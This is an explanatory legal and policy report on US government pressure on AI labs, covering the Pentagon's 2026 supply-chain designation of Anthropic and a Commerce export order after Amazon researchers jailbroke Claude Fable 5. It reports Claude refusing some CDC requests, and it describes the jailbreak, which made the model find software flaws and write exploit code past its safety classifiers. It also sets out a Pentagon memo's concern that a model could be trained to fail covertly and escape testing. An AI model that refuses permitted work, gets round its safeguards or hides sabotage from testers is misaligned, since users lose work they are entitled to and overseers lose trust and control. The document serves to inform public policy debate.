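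In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued Biden administration officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing, or right to bring the case. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show that the officials would probably harm them in the near future. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, and had begun doing so before many of their conversations with the officials. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

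### What a lab would have to prove

Suppose a Commerce Department official is reviewing a large cloud company's application for a chip licence. She phones the company's head of government relations, complains about a lab that has criticised the president's AI policy, and says she hopes the company is "thinking about its friends". Three weeks later, the company gives another customer a block of chips that the lab had expected to get. The other customer had offered a higher price.

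The lab may never hear about the call. If it does and sues, it must show that the official was making a threat and that the hyperscaler would otherwise have given it the chips. The hyperscaler's employees would be the best witnesses, but their company still wants the licence, and they can truthfully cite the better offer. Even if the lab won, an order against the official would not require the hyperscaler to give the chips back.

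A lab would have some advantages over the users who sued in *Murthy*. Those users had to connect general complaints about misinformation to decisions about their own posts, whereas an official pressing a cloud company might name the lab. A lab also has a contract and a record of past deliveries, which could make a sudden change easier to spot. But it would still have to show that the pressure was likely to continue.

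Damages for past harm would be even harder to get. After the NRA's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune because it had not been clear in 2018 that her alleged conduct was unconstitutional. Federal officials have more protection, since the Supreme Court has refused to let people sue individual federal officers for damages for retaliating against speech.

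If the official wanted to punish the lab for its public criticism, *Vullo* would apply quite closely. If she was worried that the lab's model could help someone attack a power grid, the lab would first have to persuade a court that releasing the model, or restricting its use, was a form of speech. The lab could instead argue that the government had exceeded its legal powers, but courts usually review only an agency's final decisions, and a phone call is unlikely to count as one.

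### Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks and Parler

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, began releasing about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. It moved its site to Amazon's servers after attackers flooded its own servers with traffic. On 30 November, aides to Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon with questions, including whether it planned to take the site down. Amazon removed the site the next day and told the aides. Lieberman praised the decision and called on other companies to do the same.

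Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and not to cause injury. It also argued that WikiLeaks could not have checked so many documents carefully enough to protect innocent people named in them. The rights argument is fairly weak because US law gives no copyright to documents written by federal officials. The danger to people named in the cables was a more serious reason, and Amazon could have acted on it without hearing from the Senate.

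The timing still suggests that Lieberman's office had some influence. WikiLeaks had reportedly used Amazon's servers for an earlier release of secret documents in October, and Amazon had not removed it then. Another company, Tableau, took down charts about the cables the same week and said it was responding to Lieberman's public request. But the State Department had already told WikiLeaks publicly that its possession of the documents was illegal. Amazon might have acted on that warning, or on the press coverage, without any call from Lieberman's staff.

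The call probably led Amazon to decide sooner, but no one can say whether it would otherwise have kept the site. Lieberman could hold hearings but could not order Amazon to do anything, and no public evidence shows that his aides threatened the company. A court applying *Vullo* would probably have seen their questions as persuasion. WikiLeaks quickly moved back to a host in Sweden and continued publishing. It needed only a few ordinary servers, so moving was far easier than it would be for a frontier lab.

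Amazon's suspension of Parler in January 2021 did much more damage, taking it offline for about five weeks, although no official is known to have asked for the suspension. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of violent posts over several weeks. After a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, Amazon employees publicly called for Parler's removal. Some members of Congress urged Apple and Google to drop its app, but the president at the time was Trump, whose supporters were among Parler's main users. In its lawsuit, Parler accused Amazon of favouring Twitter, not of giving in to the government.

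Amazon cited its terms of service for both removals. The main evidence that politics might have influenced the first is that Lieberman's office told reporters about the call.

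## What happened when the Pentagon tried to separate Anthropic from its partners?

In February 2026, Pete Hegseth declared that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from every major cloud company that supplied it. The ban failed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude outside defence work, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad order. However, the Pentagon removed Claude from its own supply chain, and a divided appeals court upheld that decision in September. Anthropic lost its military business but kept the two limits that had started the dispute.

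### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

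These limits existed only in contracts. The Pentagon got Claude through Anthropic's partners. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what users asked it. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. For example, an agency can buy people's location records from data brokers, and a model could combine them with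 posts and purchases to profile everyone in a city.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a designation or the Defense Production Act. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

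### A ban on doing business with Anthropic

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

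That last sentence was the most extreme form of the denial route. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon. To keep that business, they would have had to stop renting data centres to Anthropic and selling Claude to their own customers, and cancel further investment. If Nvidia counted as a military supplier or partner, it could not have sold Anthropic any chips or paid the rest of its promised investment.

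Changing suppliers would not have helped Anthropic, because Microsoft and SpaceX are military contractors too. If military contractors had strictly obeyed Hegseth's post, Anthropic would probably have had to close most of its business within weeks.

But obeying would have cost Amazon more than losing its share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and would have reduced the value of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

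### The formal notice and the two laws behind it

The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic's products from Pentagon purchases involving national security systems, whether Anthropic sold them directly or as a subcontractor. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to apply the ban to defence contractors' work.

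The Pentagon relied on two laws about the risk that someone will sabotage or secretly manipulate technology the government buys. The laws differ in scope and procedure.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency, for its own purchases |
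| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly, including cloud services |
| Must the agency warn the company first? | The statute doesn't require it | Yes, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where a company can challenge it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
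| Position in November 2026 | Lin had ruled the designation unlawful | The designation was in force |

Neither law lets the Pentagon control a contractor's other business. A company that builds both fighter jets and airliners might have to stop using Claude to write software for the jets, but it could still use Claude for the airliners. Amazon could no longer supply Claude for a Pentagon project, but it could still rent servers to Anthropic and sell Claude to a bank.

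The government eventually conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider ban. Its lawyers argued that he could not have meant it literally. Yet he never withdrew it, and the lawyers refused to agree to a court order blocking it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it.

### What the partners did

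Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to customers outside defence work. They treated the formal notice, not Hegseth's post, as binding.

Microsoft also filed a brief in Lin's court asking her to block the designation temporarily. Microsoft warned that the government was endangering an AI industry the administration had helped to build, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company was taking some risk, since it has large defence contracts. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude.

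The hyperscalers were more cautious in the other lawsuit. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no brief from Microsoft, Amazon or Google in its own name. Four technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the hyperscalers belong to some of them. A trade group lets a company object to a policy without confronting the Pentagon alone. Employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief in their personal capacities.

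Smaller companies seem to have been easier to frighten. According to Lin's order, law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Because that work has nothing to do with defence, Trump's order to civilian agencies may explain the switch better than Hegseth's ban.

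Some investors reportedly urged Anthropic to de-escalate the dispute. They may have encouraged it to keep talking, but Anthropic and the Pentagon had been exchanging draft contract language since December. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which was small compared with what Anthropic has raised in total.

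### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not decide how the military may act within the law. Voters can remove elected leaders, and courts can enforce legal limits on surveillance and the use of force. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits is making military policy without answering to the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations.

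Contractual limits can also cause practical problems. If some of the people involved in a bomb plot are American, analysts searching messages for it might have to stop and ask whether the search counts as mass surveillance under Anthropic's policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception.

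Anthropic disputes that it wanted such a role. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, said under oath that the company had offered wording disclaiming any right to "control or veto" the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions. The accounts may differ because an offer to consider exceptions by phone could look like flexibility to Anthropic and like an approval process to the Pentagon.

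Michael also worried that the Pentagon could not trust Claude itself. In a four-page memo on 2 March, he argued that a supplier that objected to a mission could train the next version of its model to fail in certain situations, and that tests might miss the problem because AI models are hard to inspect. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

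The evidence for deliberate interference was thin. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question. Still, the general concern is reasonable, because testers can't test a model in every situation that might arise in a war.

The Pentagon also argued that it needed the designation because its ordinary contracting powers were not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. It could stop buying Claude, but Claude might still reach its systems inside another company's product. Lin replied that Michael's memo never mentioned this reason and that ordinary contracting rules already provided ways to exclude subcontractors.

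Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over the technology's lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure it will be available when they need it.

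These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but they don't justify stopping Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic for civilian customers, because doing so wouldn't make any military system safer.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The ruling covered Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252.

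Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

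The government's words were the best evidence of its motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same two limits for about two years and had given it Top Secret clearance.

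The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. This is the hardest part of the case to settle, because Amodei's public statement was also his refusal. Lin thought it significant that the punishment came the next day, but Hegseth had set that deadline before Amodei's statement, so the timing fits a response to the refusal as well as to the publicity. The memo's references to the press are harder for the government to explain.

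Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. He dropped that claim a week later, and the government eventually argued instead that a future version might be corrupted, a risk the Pentagon could avoid by not installing that version.

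Her other findings concerned the statute and the procedure:

- Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms.
- Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- Hegseth did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the law required.
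- Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations beforehand, which violated its right to due process.

Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately because the 2018 law sends such cases to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 8 April, three judges there refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during the war with Iran.

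The same judges ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in September. Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk the law covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to reflect the company's own views. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job, and that he had not exceeded his powers under the law or the Constitution.

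Both judges had raised similar concerns at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But both descriptions apply to every frontier model. In the case before Lin, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than competing models, so its argument against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it trusted the company.

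Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The two rulings differ partly because the statutes do. A law that covers sabotage by "any person" is easier to apply to an American company than one that names "an adversary". But the First Amendment applies to both designations, and on that question the judges disagreed more directly. Lin examined the officials' reasons closely and found them unconvincing. The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the Pentagon's judgement of the risks.

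On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the warning the law requires. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what conduct could get them excluded.

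The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. A rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract and its place in other companies' defence products. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a military data-analysis platform made by Palantir. The Pentagon had replacements available, having reportedly agreed by 1 May to use xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and models from six other companies on classified systems.

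Despite the loss, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion in early April. But Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban from late March, so these figures don't measure what that ban would have cost. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures had stood, it would have lost between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

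Anthropic kept both limits. It was still defending them in May, and there is no public sign that it has changed them since. It had already given up most of its other restrictions on the Pentagon, but it did so in direct negotiations before Hegseth threatened its partners.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, the principle Anthropic had rejected, but said the contract contained limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the wording OpenAI published, the weapons limit applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it might shrink if the Pentagon changed its policy. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

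OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in the cloud, where it can run its own safety systems, and on having its engineers work with the Pentagon. This could give OpenAI a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had with Claude. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked. Many users also objected, and some uninstalled ChatGPT.

The treatment of Anthropic may have made OpenAI more eager to settle. But Hegseth had said on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's objections, so OpenAI might have accepted similar terms anyway. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft or Amazon pressed OpenAI to sign.

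### How well the two routes worked

The attempt to cut Anthropic off from its partners failed to change its decision because the government could not get the largest partners to act. Anthropic depended on them so heavily that losing them would have been devastating, and it had no alternative. But Hegseth's order had no legal basis, and following it would have been expensive for the partners. They could also obey the formal notice at little cost without leaving Anthropic.

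The Pentagon did achieve its narrower aim of removing Claude from its systems, which was mostly a customer's decision about what to buy. Contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work, but no hyperscaler had to withhold compute.

Persuasion achieved even less. Investors reportedly asked for calm, but Anthropic kept its limits and sued five days after receiving the formal notice. Microsoft's most visible attempt at persuasion was addressed to a judge, in support of Anthropic.

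The ban was also unusually easy to resist because Hegseth announced it publicly. His post gave Anthropic something to challenge in court and gave Lin evidence of his motives. If he had spoken privately to Amazon instead, Anthropic might not have had either advantage.

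## How did a warning from Amazon lead to the shutdown of two Anthropic models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to unnamed sources, Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, had told senior officials the day before the order that Amazon's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. His warning probably prompted the order, but Amazon withheld nothing from Anthropic, and the government used its own legal powers on the lab.

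The main dates are well documented. Most accounts of the conversations on 11 and 12 June come from people who spoke anonymously.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic's statements |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials and the Treasury secretary what Amazon found | Unnamed sources; Amazon won't discuss it |
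| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Commerce's order reaches Anthropic | Anthropic's statement; the letter |
| 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Press reports |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 | A second letter; Anthropic's statement |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | A third letter; Anthropic's statement |
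| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic's statement |

### Two versions of one model

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of American companies an early version of Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that Mythos could discover unknown software flaws and combine several into a complete attack. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's first members.

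Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would still be some way from anything dangerous. Anthropic also said at the launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards.

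Anthropic had notified the government of Fable's release several times and the government had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

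### Amazon's finding and Jassy's calls

Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from revealing. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Jassy was on a call with White House officials about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. He mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other labs' models.

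These sources make the warning sound almost accidental, but another unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, Fortune, 14 June 2026). Both accounts could be true if officials had asked for Amazon's views earlier and Jassy used the call to reply. Amazon's only public comment slightly supports the second account. A spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details.

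Other companies also contacted officials. A Reuters source said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. No one has publicly named them, and it isn't known whether they had found weaknesses themselves or were reacting to Amazon's report.

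### The calls on 12 June

The White House asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings and concluded that the evidence was sufficient, according to Digital Today. If Amazon first shared them on Thursday, the review took less than a day.

Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

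Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how easy it was to reach Amodei. Officials told Politico that they could not reach him at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a person close to the company says officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

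David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the administration's version that weekend. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

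### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the "deemed export" rule in American export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce applied this idea to the use of AI models, so Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

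US citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. For example, if a hospital in Ohio gave its whole staff access to Fable through one account and a nurse on a work visa typed a question, Anthropic could have broken the law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this problem as the reason for cutting off all customers at once.

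The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters the order was "not well thought-out" because it applied even to Canadians and Britons working at the company.

### The law Commerce cited

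Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*.

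The letter cited a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order covered foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation concerns only certain countries' military intelligence services.

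The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which usually means handing over something like source code. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but they never see its code or weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

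Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, might themselves be controlled technology. To justify banning all foreign use, though, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

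Anthropic complied with the order and did not contest it in court, but another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

### What the government left unexplained

Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he gave no evidence and did not explain what those users could do with Fable that they could not do with other models. Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of the jailbreak.

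Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. That would help explain the haste. But Semafor could not determine what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the controls. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

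At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce body that tests AI models, does that kind of assessment. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

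Kessler's answer is the only on-the-record account of the decision from an official responsible for export controls. It conflicts somewhat with a Wall Street Journal report, quoted by Slashdot (2026), that Jassy's conversations prompted the decision, but a call can start an evaluation without being the legal basis for an order. The Journal also reported that security researchers began testing Amazon's claims shortly after Jassy made them.

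### How serious was the flaw?

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government, to review Amazon's report. She found the technique simple, but told Axios that the researchers had asked Fable the kind of question people need to ask when defending their own software. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on 15 June that she thought any attempt to fix the weakness "would only weaken the model for defense".

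The company under investigation had brought in Moussouris, but others with no connection to it agreed with her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, arguing that existing models, including Chinese ones, could already find flaws in code in much the same way. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said Amazon's report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, which was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire.

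Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could repeat them.

The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

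That argument doesn't depend on how dangerous Amazon's examples were. Fable is Mythos with stronger safeguards, so its safety depends on them. If one company could get around some of them within two days, a hostile government with more time might get around the rest and gain access to Mythos's abilities. The argument's weakness is that Amazon's technique did not reach any ability unique to Mythos, according to Anthropic, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

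CAISI's reported opinion also makes the order harder to justify. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already held that view of the original safeguards on 12 June, Commerce either overrode its own experts or had a reason it has not disclosed. But they may have reached that view only in the following weeks.

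Personal and political hostility may also have played a part. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had angered the White House by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This may explain why officials had little patience with Anthropic's reply, but it doesn't prove that they invented the security concern.

### What Anthropic agreed to

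Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), its letter also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable stayed offline until Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

Lutnick's letter of that date lists what Anthropic had agreed to do, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post (*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Anthropic's announcement gives more detail.

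| Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|
| Find and address the models' security risks | Investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell officials and let them test the new safeguards |
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models | Give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security; help develop a voluntary industry standard |
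| Tell the government about malicious activity | Share reports on misuse before publishing them; join a government clearing house for software flaws |
| No equivalent in the published list | Provide staff and compute for joint research |

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says the classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted.

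Some of these commitments continued existing work. Anthropic had let the government test models before release for nearly two years, and an executive order of 2 June had already proposed a voluntary system in which officials could see new models up to 30 days early. But Anthropic now had much more reason to cooperate, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

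Neither list requires Anthropic to get permission before releasing a model. But Lutnick wrote on X that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In September he told an interviewer that "they've done what we asked", as Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block the release of unsafe models, provided that the power came from a statute and was used through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It complained that Commerce's order met none of those conditions.

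### Amazon's reasons and its conflict of interest

Amazon had good reasons to report what it found. Many companies and government agencies run their systems on its cloud and would be among the victims if attackers learned to use Fable. Amazon had also joined Glasswing to help find dangers like this early. If Jassy had said nothing and someone had used the technique to attack a bank, Amazon would have had to explain why it protected its investment instead of warning the authorities.

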